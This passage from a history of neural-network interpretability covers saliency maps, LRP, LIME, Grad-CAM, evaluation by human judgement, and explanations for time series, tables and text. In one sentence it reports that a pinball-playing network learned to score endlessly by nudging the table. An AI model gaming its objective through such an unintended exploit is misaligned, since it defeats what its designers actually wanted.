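With a = 1, b = 2 and c = 0.5, the score is 2 + 1 = 3. The derivative is 2 for a, 0.5 for b (the value of c) and 2 for c (the value of b). Covering a pixel means replacing its value, and the table shows the result of replacing it with 0, which might stand for black, and with 0.5, which might stand for grey.

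| Pixel | Value | Gradient | Fall in score when set to 0 | Fall in score when set to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| c | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A gradient map would make a and c equally bright and leave b dim. A map made by covering the pixels with black would make a the brightest, with b and c equal. Using grey instead would leave c completely dark, because c was already grey.

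These numbers are all correct, but they measure different things. The gradient measures how the score responds to a tiny change in a pixel, while occlusion measures how it responds to replacing the pixel's value altogether. Someone worried about slight camera noise would want the gradient, and someone asking what the score depended on would probably want occlusion. But a viewer who sees only one heatmap cannot tell that the others would look different, and the heatmaps don't show which one to believe. Abdalla raises the same problem for real photographs. He notes that gradients describe sensitivity only at one input and can miss a pixel's overall importance, and he asks how anyone should choose when the methods conflict.

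The figures for black squares also add up to 4, although the whole score is only 3. The product bc contributes 1 to the score and disappears if either b or c becomes zero, so occlusion counts it twice. Real networks multiply and combine their inputs in far more complicated ways, and nobody can check the answer by reading the formula.

### Why pixels were convenient

All these methods benefit from being able to change a pixel slightly. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, but a network will accept any value in between. A small change to a photograph produces an almost identical photograph, which the network can also score. Researchers could therefore apply the calculus they already used for training to the input.

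Gradients saved a lot of computation because images contain many numbers. AlexNet's input was 224 pixels wide and 224 high, with three colour values per pixel, for a total of 150,528 numbers. Testing each number separately would take 150,528 runs, while computing the gradient takes one backward pass. The heart-disease records in the previous section had only 13 features, so testing each one would take 13 runs and a gradient would save very little.

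Attributions for an image are also easy to display. Simonyan and colleagues' map has the same rows and columns as the photograph, so a program can lay one directly over the other. A single pixel means little on its own, as Bau notes, but neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same thing, so a few thousand attributions can form the shape of an ear.

Convolutional networks rely on this property as well. Krizhevsky and colleagues explained that such networks assume that nearby pixels are related and that the same patterns can occur anywhere in an image. These assumptions let the network have far fewer connections, which makes it easier to train. The success of image classifiers and the convenience of explaining them were therefore connected causes, since both depended partly on the relationship between neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

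Changing pixels gradually does not guarantee a readable image. In *Inceptionism*, a post on Google's research blog, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) described starting from random noise and adjusting the image to raise a classifier's score for "banana". They reported that this did not work very well until they also required the image to share some statistics with natural photographs, such as a correlation between neighbouring pixels. The bananas were therefore recognisable partly because the researchers had added knowledge of what photographs look like.

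One of their pictures seemed to reveal a fault. When they optimised images for "dumbbell", the dumbbells came with muscular arms attached, and they suggested that the network might never have seen one without an arm holding it. The arm would then be a spurious cue, which people would easily have missed in a table of accuracy figures. But they reported no test on photographs of dumbbells without arms, which would have shown whether the network needed the arm to recognise them.

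Other pictures in the post became far better known. For these, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from an ordinary photograph, picked a layer, and repeatedly adjusted the photograph to strengthen whatever that layer already responded to. A cloud that looked slightly like a bird became more like one with each round, until a detailed bird appeared in the sky. The network had trained mostly on animals, so animals appeared throughout the pictures. Popular outlets covered the results, including Digital Trends in *Google Inceptionism may be cooler than the real thing*. Google released the code under the name DeepDream, and Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) reported that it "grew into a small art movement". Many people who had never heard of a saliency map saw these pictures, though they could learn little from them about why a classifier chose a particular label.

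DeepDream would have been harder to make for text. A pixel can be made 1% brighter, but a language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and there is no small step from one token to the next. The network does turn each token into a list of numbers, and researchers can calculate derivatives for those numbers. But if they follow the derivatives, they will usually arrive at a list that matches no real token, and they then have to decide which one to use instead. Covering part of the input is also harder with text. A photograph of a dog with a grey square on it still plainly shows a dog, but removing "not" from "not good" reverses the meaning. Researchers can still make gradient maps for text, as Bau notes, with one value for each token, but they have to make more decisions to do so.

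Sound recordings also have continuous values, so continuity alone cannot explain why researchers preferred images. Mordvintsev and colleagues began their post by crediting neural networks with remarkable recent progress in image classification and speech recognition, but showed only images. A gradient map is no harder to calculate for a recording than for a photograph. However, if drawn over the sound wave, it would highlight parts of a line in which hardly anyone can recognise a word.

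## 2015 to 2019: explanations judged against what people see

Researchers have no list of the features a neural network really used, so they cannot directly check a heatmap suggesting that a classifier relied on a dog's ears. With photographs, human judgment is a partial substitute for such a list, because almost anyone can see where the dog is. A viewer who knows no machine learning can judge in a few seconds whether the highlighted region makes sense, then do the same for dozens of other images.

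This judgement is worth relying on because it can reveal failures that test accuracy hides. Test images usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a spurious cue that helped the model in training will also help it in the test. A person knows that a dog on a beach is still a dog, even though the collection may not show one there. Someone who sees the lawn highlighted in an explanation can therefore predict that the model may fail on a dog photographed elsewhere.

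The argument assumes that the heatmap is faithful. Using a heatmap to judge the model requires trusting the heatmap, and judging the heatmap requires trusting the model, so a single picture cannot support both. Several papers that introduced explanation methods in these years made both judgements.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015), Bach, Binder and colleagues wanted heatmaps that would let a human expert "intuitively" verify a classification. Their method, LRP, gives each pixel a relevance score, positive if the pixel is evidence for the label and negative if it is evidence against it. A pixel-wise explanation, in their sense, should divide the output among the pixels, whereas a gradient map shows how the output would respond to a small change in them.

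The relevances of the pixels must add up to the classifier's output f(x), and so must the relevances of the units in every layer in between:

f(x) = Σ Rᵢ (last hidden layer) = … = Σ Rᵢ (first hidden layer) = Σ Rᵢ (pixels).

This is the conservation rule. The calculation starts with the output, whose relevance is f(x), and works backwards. Each unit k passes its relevance to the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. If unit i has activation aᵢ and its connection to k has weight wᵢₖ, its share is

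Rᵢ←ₖ = Rₖ · aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ.

Suppose a unit with relevance 6 received 3 from one input and −1 from another, for a total of 2. The first input gets a relevance of 6 × 3/2 = 9 and the second gets 6 × (−1)/2 = −3, which add up to 6. If an input feeds several units, its relevance is the sum of its shares from all of them.

Conservation rules out the double counting in the earlier three-pixel example, where the falls in score added up to 4 although the score was only 3. But it doesn't determine how to divide the score among the pixels. Pixel a contributed 2 and the product of b and c contributed 1. Giving a 2 points and b and c half a point each satisfies the rule, but so does giving all 3 points to a. Bach and colleagues acknowledged that conservation alone doesn't guarantee a unique or meaningful answer. They showed this with a rule that conserves relevance but gives every pixel the same sign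 as the output, so that no pixel could count against a label the classifier had chosen. They therefore presented LRP as a set of constraints that several algorithms could meet.

The proportional rule also produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. Contributions of 3 and −2.9 add up to 0.1, so a relevance of 2 would be split into 60 and −58. A common remedy adds a constant, ε, to the size of the denominator, which loses some relevance. With ε = 1, the shares become about 5.5 and −5.3, and only about 0.18 of the original 2 remains.

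In a follow-up paper, *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) extended LRP to an older kind of image classifier. They used ε = 100 because it gave the best heatmaps, even though it violated conservation. They measured heatmap quality by scrambling image regions in order of relevance and recording how fast the classifier's score fell. A faster fall meant a better heatmap, and theirs did much better than a random order. They reported this test only after remarking that a human could assess the heatmaps intuitively, and that it made perfect sense for wheels to matter for "bike", rails for "train" and tableware for "dining table".

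### LIME and the huskies

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a network's outputs, whereas LRP needs access to its interior. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argued that an explanation should use components that people understand, whatever features the model uses. For images, they built explanations from superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels that people can recognize, such as a dog's ear or a stretch of snow.

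LIME greys out a random selection of superpixels, runs the classifier on the result, and repeats this many times with different selections. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the classifier's score from the list of superpixels left visible. If z′ is that list, written as ones and zeros, and f(z) is the score for the altered image z, LIME looks for the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − w·z′)², where π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

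D(x, z) measures how far the altered image z is from the original x. π(z) makes the fit local by counting slightly altered images for more than heavily altered ones, and σ sets how quickly that influence fades with distance. LIME also limits how many superpixels can have a non-zero weight, ten in the paper's image example, and shows the viewer those with the largest positive weights. One explanation of Inception, a Google image network, took around ten minutes.

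Ribeiro and colleagues used Inception to show how an explanation could make an error look reasonable. The network had labelled an acoustic guitar as an electric one, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which both kinds have. They wrote that this increases trust in the classifier. They also noted that superpixels cannot explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the tint covers the whole image.

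For their best-known experiment, LIME's developers deliberately built a bad classifier. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It then predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations.

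| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The second row is more impressive, since 17 students already distrusted the classifier before they saw any explanation. No comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second look at the photographs, though probably not most of a rise from 12 to 25. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that the sample was small. The task was also easy to do by intuition, because the cue, snow, was a single visible thing with an everyday name and is obviously not part of a wolf.

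The paper's other two studies with people used text. A classifier that separated newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism scored 94.0% on held-out posts but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which occurred in 22% of the training posts, almost all of them in the atheism group. A second version, trained without many of these words, scored lower on the posts (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%). After seeing explanations, crowd workers with no machine learning expertise usually picked the second version as the better one, although the first was more accurate on the posts. Other workers improved the first version by crossing out irrelevant words, in three rounds of under four minutes each.

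These results complicate the idea that interpretability researchers favoured images because people can check them quickly, since readers seem able to spot an irrelevant word much as viewers spot snow in a picture.

### Grad-CAM and its crowd workers

LIME was slow and worked with any model. Grad-CAM was fast and made for convolutional networks. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, began from the fact that the last convolutional layer still preserves the layout of the photograph, while its filters respond to things like parts of objects. Each filter k produces a sheet of activations Aᵏ, and Grad-CAM calculates how much the score y for a chosen label depends on that sheet, averaged over its Z positions:

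αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the sheets, weighted by these numbers, and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Suppose a layer has only two filters, one for ears with α = 0.5 and one for grass with α = −0.2. Where the ear filter's activation is 4 and the grass filter's is 1, the map's value is (0.5 × 4) − (0.2 × 1) = 1.8. On the lawn, where the activations are 0 and 6, the total is −1.2, which the method replaces with 0. The finished map is coarse, 14 by 14 for the networks in the paper, and a program enlarges it to cover the photograph. Selvaraju and colleagues also multiplied it by a guided backpropagation picture to restore fine detail, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM.

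The Grad-CAM paper sought explanation maps that differed from label to label. In a photograph of a dog and a cat, guided backpropagation gives almost the same picture for both labels, whereas Grad-CAM highlights the animal that the label names. The paper states that a "good" visual explanation should "localize the target category in the image" and show fine detail. By this definition, if a classifier identified dogs by the lawn around them, a map that correctly highlighted the lawn would not be a good explanation.

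Their first study with people tested this property. They chose photographs with two kinds of object, showed 43 crowd workers an explanation for one of the two, and asked which object it depicted. The workers were right 61.23% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, 53.33% with the deconvnet and 44.44% with guided backpropagation. Guessing would give about 50%, so guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues had recommended for its sharper pictures, seems not to have helped the workers identify the object. Selvaraju and colleagues remarked that its pictures were more aesthetically pleasing than the deconvnet's but less informative on this test.

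The second study, on trust, compared AlexNet with the more accurate VGG-16, using only photographs that both had labelled correctly. 54 workers saw an explanation from each network and rated which seemed more reliable, from −2 (clearly AlexNet) to +2 (clearly VGG-16). The average rating was 1.27 with Guided Grad-CAM and 1.00 with guided backpropagation. People could tell which network was better from the explanations alone, but the older method, guided backpropagation, already produced most of the effect. With only two networks, it is also unclear whether the workers sensed which one reasoned better or just preferred VGG-16's pictures. Later user studies found weaker benefits.

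A third of the papers in Nauta and colleagues' review offered only anecdotes as evidence, so testing explanations on people was more than many researchers did. Selvaraju and colleagues also tested faithfulness, by comparing their maps with occlusion maps on 2,510 images. They measured rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps put all regions in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated. Grad-CAM scored 0.254, which is weak agreement but better than the 0.168 for guided backpropagation.

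In one demonstration, Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that VGG-16 classified it as an airliner with a probability above 0.9999. The probability of "tiger cat" fell below one in a quadrillion. Grad-CAM's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" still highlighted the dog and the cat. The researchers took this as a sign of robustness, but a viewer would probably find both maps convincing and learn nothing from them about why the network classified the photograph as an airliner.

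Simpler versions of the trust study soon followed. For *Grad-CAM++* (2017), 13 people with no knowledge of the field compared maps from Grad-CAM and the new method for 250 photographs. They knew the label and picked the map that best described the object. The new method scored 109.69 and Grad-CAM 56.08, with the rest judged about even. *Grad-CAM++* presented this as evidence that the new method "invokes greater trust in the model". But the participants had judged how well a coloured patch covered an object, which they could have done without knowing that a model existed. *SS-CAM* (2020) used much the same test with 10 people.

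### The pointing game

Collecting votes takes time, and vision researchers already had large datasets in which people had marked where the objects were. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*, used these marks in an automatic test they called the pointing game. A program makes a heatmap for a label known to apply, such as "dog", and finds the heatmap's brightest point. The point counts as a hit if it lies on a dog or within 15 pixels of one. The score is the share of hits for each label, averaged over all the labels.

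The results below are for one network, GoogLeNet, on photographs from PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard vision dataset. The harder images are those where the object is small and something else is also present.

| Method | All images | Harder images |
|---|---|---|
| Always pointing at the centre | 69.5% | 42.6% |
| LRP | 72.8% | 50.2% |
| Deconvnet | 74.3% | 49.4% |
| Gradient map | 79.3% | 61.4% |
| Class activation mapping, Grad-CAM's predecessor | 80.8% | 61.9% |
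| Zhang and colleagues' method | 85.1% | 72.3% |

Photographers tend to put their subject in the middle, so always pointing there scores nearly 70%, even though this method ignores both the network and the photograph. With another network, LRP scored 68.1%, slightly below this baseline. Zhang and colleagues reported the baseline themselves and added the harder images because the game was trivial when one object filled the picture.

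The pointing game is a sensible test of finding objects, which was Zhang and colleagues' main aim. As a test of explanations, it has the same flaw as the localisation contest that Simonyan and colleagues entered, because an accurate heatmap scores badly if the classifier relies on the wrong part of the image. In one of Zhang and colleagues' own examples, the map for "sink" peaked on the tap. They listed this as a failure and explained that taps and sinks often occur together. But if the network did recognise sinks by their taps, the map was accurate. Elsewhere in the paper, their map for "father" highlighted a child, which they treated as a discovery about what the network had learned.

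### Where people look

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) used a record of what people look at, rather than outlines of objects, as the standard for comparison. They studied models that answer questions about photographs, such as "How many players are visible in the image?" Some of these models have an attention mechanism, which weights each region of the image before the model answers. Das and colleagues tested whether these weights matched where people look.

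Researchers showed crowd workers a blurred photograph with a question and its answer, and asked them to sharpen as few regions as possible while still allowing someone else to answer the question. About 800 workers produced maps of the sharpened regions for nearly 60,000 pairs of questions and images. The maps captured most of the information needed to answer, since other people shown only the partly sharpened photographs answered with 78.7% accuracy, compared with 80.0% for the originals.

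On 1,374 test pairs, the rank correlation between two people's attention maps averaged 0.623. The best model's correlation with people was only 0.264, lower than that of a program that predicts where people look when they have no question to answer (0.497) and that of a map brightest in the middle (0.458). When Das and colleagues kept only the human maps that did not favour the centre, the best model's correlation fell to 0.114 and the program's to −0.063. The model's attention therefore depended somewhat on the question, but bore little resemblance to a person's.

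Das and colleagues concluded that the models did not seem to look at the same regions as people. Selvaraju and colleagues, three of whom had also worked on that study, took a model without an attention mechanism and compared its Grad-CAM maps with the same human maps. They found a correlation of 0.136 and called the model surprisingly good at finding the right regions. Das and colleagues were comparing their figure with agreement between people, while Selvaraju and colleagues were comparing theirs with chance. Neither figure shows whether a map was faithful to the model, because a model can answer correctly from a region that people would not have chosen. The best model in the study by Das and colleagues presumably sometimes did so, since its accuracy was 62.1%.

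### The horse tag

The most persuasive successes came from heatmaps that looked wrong. *Analyzing Classifiers* compared a deep network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises statistics of small patches across the image. On PASCAL VOC 2007, the two were almost equally good at ranking photographs with horses above those without, with average precisions of 81.60% and 80.45%. LRP's heatmaps for the deep network highlighted the horse, but those for the Fisher vector classifier highlighted the bottom left corner, where a closer look revealed a small copyright tag.

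Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues described the case in more detail in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019). About a fifth of the horse photographs carried the tag, which named the picture's source, but nobody had noticed it among the dataset's 9,963 images. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's decision but hardly affected the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse". The paper's title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

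These experiments matter more than the heatmap because the odd bright corner could have been a fault in LRP, and the Ferrari experiment ruled that out. The heatmap was still very useful because it showed the researchers where to look. Otherwise they might have had to go through thousands of photographs without knowing what to look for.

Grad-CAM led to a similar discovery. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses in pictures from an image search, and the maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied LRP to a network that played a pinball video game, and found that the heatmaps did not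 highlight the flippers. The network had learned to score endlessly by nudging the table, which would soon have ended the game on a real machine.

Each explanation was valuable because it went against intuition, which the researchers could recognise only because they already knew that a copyright tag isn't part of a horse and that pinball involves flippers. A heatmap centred on the horse would have reassured them but taught them little. Yet the pointing game would count a heatmap centred on the tag as a miss, and participants asked to pick the map that best described the horse would reject it. Researchers who chose methods by such tests would tend to discard the ones most likely to expose a model's reliance on irrelevant cues like the tag.

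*Analyzing Classifiers* used the same kind of human marks in a way that avoids this problem. It divided the average relevance outside the box around an object by the average relevance inside it, and took a high ratio to show that the classifier relied on context. The ratio was high for the Fisher vector classifier on boats, which it recognised largely by the water beneath them. The paper warned that such a classifier would probably fail on boats out of the water. It did not raise this concern about recognising trains by their rails, which it presented as an example of a heatmap that made sense. Intuition is a less fixed standard than the example of locating a dog suggests, because people also expect certain things to appear together and may not object when a classifier relies on one to recognise the other.

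People can also miss a visible error. The deep network accepted only square images, so a program filled in the borders of non-square ones. For aeroplanes this filling was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye without noticing this. They found it only after a program grouped similar heatmaps and showed that those for aeroplanes fell into unusually distinct groups. When they changed how the borders were filled, the network's output changed considerably.

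### Chest X-rays

In medicine, fewer people know what the right answer looks like. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test how well networks detected pneumonia at hospitals outside their training data. They concluded that results from the training hospitals may overstate how well a network will do in practice (quoted in *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models*, 2021).

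A preprint from the same group, *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (2018), describes the networks as biased by hospital system. If one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, a network can raise its score by recognising the hospital. The networks may have done this partly from the type of scan. Most X-rays from one hospital came from portable machines, which staff use for patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all those from another were of outpatients. The group said it could not fully determine what caused the bias.

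In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a network to ignore a related clue, the direction in which the X-rays had passed through the patient. Its predictions at outside hospitals improved.

The evidence in these studies came mainly from measuring performance at other hospitals, which requires no heatmap. A heatmap might not have helped much, because differences between scanners can affect the whole image, like the sepia tint that LIME cannot explain. Other cues appear in only one part of the image. According to the preprint, X-rays of a collapsed lung often show the chest drain used to treat it, so a network may learn to find the drain and then miss patients who don't yet have one. A radiologist who saw a heatmap centred on the drain would recognise the problem. Most other people would see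 a bright patch about where they would expect lung disease to be.

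## 2016 to 2021: why text, tables and time series drew less attention

Most people can judge whether a heatmap over a photo of a dog makes sense. Fewer can do this for a chest X-ray, and hardly anyone can for a recording of engine vibrations. If researchers favoured images because they could judge explanations at a glance, they should also have favoured other data that people read easily and neglected data that people read badly. Text, tables and time series allow a rough test of this, since each has some of the advantages of images but lacks others.

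### Time series

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as the temperature of a bearing every second. It shares most of the properties that made pixels convenient. The values are continuous, so a program can calculate how a small change in each would affect the model's output. Neighbouring values are usually related, and a convolutional network can slide its filters along the series as it would across an image.

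Heatmap methods needed little change to work on time series. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) on Time Series Data*, Rojat, Puget and colleagues (2021) surveyed methods for explaining convolutional networks trained on time series and noted that all of them came from computer vision. Several groups had used class activation mapping, the predecessor of Grad-CAM, on data such as X-ray diffraction measurements and data about surgeons' skill. When applied to a time series, the method highlights a stretch of the series instead of a region of a picture.

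Researchers paid less attention to explaining models of time series than to explaining models of images or text. Rojat and colleagues suggest that this "might be caused by the unintuitive nature of time series". People grasp a photograph or a sentence at once, but they are not used to reading a line that rises and falls. Even sound, which they hear all the time, is something they rarely see as a signal. Judging explanations by eye may therefore work less well for time series, because the viewer needs expert knowledge or further processing of the data.

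Rojat and colleagues qualify each step of this explanation with "might" or "may". It is a plausible conjecture from people who know the field. For the claim that time series are unintuitive, they cite Siddiqui and colleagues, who developed TSViz, a tool for visualising networks that process time series.

The electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity as a line, illustrates the difficulty. Dakshit, Dakshit and colleagues (2022), in *Core-set Selection Using Metrics-based Explanations (CSUME) for multiclass ECG*, explain that the heights, number and spacing of its peaks help to identify heart conditions. If the tallest peaks come at 0, 0.8, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.8 seconds, the gaps between them are 0.8, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.8 seconds. A network might report an irregular rhythm because of the 0.4-second gap.

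A faithful heatmap of this recording could colour the peaks at 1.6 and 2.0 seconds, the flat stretch between them, or both. A cardiologist would have to work out that the colour stood for the distance between the peaks, since the same peaks would also be coloured if the network had relied on their height. Heatmaps of photographs can also be ambiguous, because a highlighted ear could mean that the network used its shape or its colour. But it is still useful to know that the network relied on the ear, whereas it isn't useful to know only that it relied on the signal around 1.5 seconds.

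Heatmaps are also harder to draw on time series than on photographs. A program can lay transparent colours over a photograph without hiding it, but a line plot has little surface to colour. *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations* (Schlegel and Keim, 2021) reviewed the designs researchers had tried. Van der Westhuizen and Lasenby removed the line from their ECG plots and drew a coloured circle at every time point. Later circles covered some earlier ones, and the colours made the important moments hard to pick out. Siddiqui and colleagues coloured the line itself, with red for high relevance, but a line that fades from white to red can be hard to see.

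For energy consumption data, Assaf and Schumann left out the line plot and showed only a row of coloured rectangles made with Grad-CAM. Even domain experts found some of the patterns hard to explain. Other groups put the colours behind the line, but very relevant points often appeared right next to irrelevant ones. People expect a network to learn patterns over time, so neither experts nor laypeople know how to interpret an isolated important instant.

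Schlegel and Keim conclude that heatmaps on time series are "rather hard to interpret even for experts". They cite earlier work from Schlegel's own group, and the conclusion is better read as an informed judgement than a measured result.

The difficulty of judging explanations by eye led some researchers to tests that don't need a human viewer. Schlegel, Keim and colleagues observe in *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) that people usually verify explanations by looking at individual images or texts. Raw sensor signals can't be checked this way, because domain experts often have to convert them first, for example into a mixture of frequencies. If the network worked on the raw signal, the conversion may lose information the network used.

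One preregistered study proposed an automated check of attributions for time series. A program would change the values of the 5% of time points with the highest attributions and measure how much worse the network performed. If the attributions were good, performance should fall further than after changes to randomly chosen points. The plan covered 15 attribution methods, six kinds of network, seven ways of changing the values and three kinds of task.

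The plan needed many ways of changing the values because no single value reliably represents the absence of information in a time series. Black or grey roughly works for an image, but zero may be an ordinary reading on a thermometer, and a sudden zero can itself influence the network. The plan therefore also used the average, the inverse of the original value, and stretches of the series in shuffled order.

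Dakshit and colleagues also used numbers instead of pictures. One of their measures compares the gaps between peaks in an ECG recording with the gaps in a network layer's version of it. They meant it for developers, not for doctors or patients.

Time series are therefore good evidence for the role of sight, because they are as mathematically convenient as images but people can't quickly check an explanation by eye. But they also differ from photographs in other ways. No success with time series drew in outsiders as AlexNet did, and much of the data belongs to specialised fields. A shortage of shared data is a less likely reason, because the UCR archive alone had 128 labelled time series datasets by 2020.

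### Tables

Dakshit and colleagues agree that time series had received less attention, but they say explanation research had favoured images and tables, while Rojat and colleagues say it had favoured images and text. Neither group gives counts, but tables were the most common input in the counts for healthcare, which supports Dakshit and colleagues at least for medicine. Researchers there did explain models that used tables, but mostly without pictures.

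Schlegel and Keim point out that you can reorder the columns in many tables without losing information, so a heatmap of a patient's record would have no fixed shape. But each column has a name, and a list of those names with a number beside each is a usable explanation.

SHAP produces such a list by dividing a prediction among the features. Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk of heart disease on average, but 30% for one patient. Knowing only her age would raise the prediction to 18%, and knowing only her cholesterol would raise it to 14%. The credit each feature gets depends on which is added first.

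| Order | Age adds | Cholesterol adds |
|---|---|---|
| Age first | 8 points | 12 points |
| Cholesterol first | 16 points | 4 points |
| Average | 12 points | 8 points |

SHAP reports the averages, which add up to the 20 points that need explaining. For n features, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the prediction when the model knows only the features in S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

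A model usually needs a value in every column, so a common way to calculate v(S) is to fill in the unknown columns from other patients' records and average the predictions. This can create impossible patients, such as a five-year-old who has smoked for 40 years. The grey square on a photograph causes a similar problem, because the network's training images may not have included one.

The heart-disease records that Craven and Shavlik used have 13 features, which form 2¹³ = 8,192 possible sets, few enough for a computer to go through them all. AlexNet's input has 150,528 numbers, and the count of possible sets has more than 45,000 digits. Programs that apply SHAP to images therefore have to estimate each feature's share of the prediction from a sample of sets, or treat whole patches of the image as single features. Tables are more convenient than images for this kind of calculation, while the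 reverse is true for gradients.

Column names also make rules practical, as in the rule extraction of the 1990s. People who make predictions from tables can often use a model they can read directly. Schlegel and Keim call such models good alternatives in critical fields like healthcare and criminal justice, but add that opaque models often perform best. A bank that uses a short decision tree has little use for a method that explains neural networks. This probably explains much of why research on deep networks neglected tables while explainable AI as a whole did not.

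### Text

Ease of checking does not by itself explain why researchers concentrated on vision, since it should have attracted them to text about as strongly. Rojat and colleagues group text with photographs as something people understand instinctively, and crowd workers with no training used the words LIME highlighted to improve a text classifier within minutes.

Text also attracted many interpretability researchers, but a few years later than images, and most of them used other methods. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, date the first focused studies of linguistic structure in neural networks to around 2016. Many of these examined the LSTM, a network that reads a sentence one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers as its memory. Language researchers occasionally borrowed saliency maps from vision, but they more often asked what the numbers inside the network represented.

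After the program word2vec appeared in 2013, many researchers studied the geometry of word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a model. For example, subtracting the embedding for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a result close to the embedding for "queen". Critics soon found that a word's position also depended heavily on how common it was, and that many interesting properties of embeddings had little to do with how well a model performed.

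Much of the field's early work studied grammar. In the sentence "The dogs behind the fence bark", the verb must agree with "dogs", although "fence" is closer. A network that had only learned to match the nearest noun would predict "barks". In 2016, Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg studied whether LSTMs learn such dependencies. Grammar determines the correct verb, so nobody has to judge whether an explanation looks convincing.

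Researchers use probing to learn what information a network's internal numbers contain, rather than just what the network does. A researcher runs many sentences through a trained network and saves its hidden state, the list of numbers it holds at each word. She then trains a small second model, the probe, to predict something from that list, such as whether the subject of the sentence is plural. If the probe succeeds on new sentences, the hidden state contains that information. Many early papers found that lower layers encoded local features of a sentence, much as the lower layers of image networks encode edges.

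A probe that succeeds may have learned the grammar itself instead of finding it in the network. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that, without careful design, many probing methods seemed to extract more information from random embeddings than from trained ones. Researchers responded with better baselines and simpler probes. Even a good probe doesn't show whether the network uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the output changes.

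Attention offered something closer to a heatmap. Researchers first developed it for translation, and it is used throughout the Transformer, the design behind nearly all later language models. To update its representation of a token, a Transformer takes a weighted sum of lists of numbers from the tokens it can draw on. Researchers can easily display the weights as a grid or as lines between words. In 2019 several studies reported that some of these weights followed grammatical relationships, and one by Voita and colleagues tested this by intervening on the model.

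But a large attention weight doesn't always mean a large influence. Suppose one token has a weight of 0.8 and a list of numbers whose overall size is 0.1, while another has a weight of 0.2 and a list whose overall size is 3. The first contributes 0.08 and the second 0.6. An attention map would show the first token as four times as important, although the second contributes more than seven times as much. By 2019, language researchers were debating the limits of attention as an explanation, and some proposed measures that take more of the model's computation into account.

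Other studies linked single units to sentiment, syntax, bias or particular sequences of tokens, as Le and colleagues had linked one to cats. Many checked the link by altering the unit's activation. Some critics doubted that anyone could explain a large model as the sum of such parts.

These researchers also created places to publish. Many of them had struggled to find an audience before the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, which, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe, immediately became one of the most popular workshops at any Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference. In 2020 the ACL's main conference gave interpretability and analysis its own track. Saphra and Wiegreffe come from this community, whose later relations with the mechanistic interpretability researchers who moved to language models were sometimes tense. They have an interest in showing how much their community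 had already done, but the dates of the workshop and the track do not depend on their opinion.

Human readability alone therefore cannot explain vision's lead. Deep learning succeeded earlier in vision than in language, which explains part of the gap. Convolutional networks took over image recognition soon after 2012, but Transformers came to dominate the standard language tests only around 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe connect the growth of language interpretability with the spread of Transformers.

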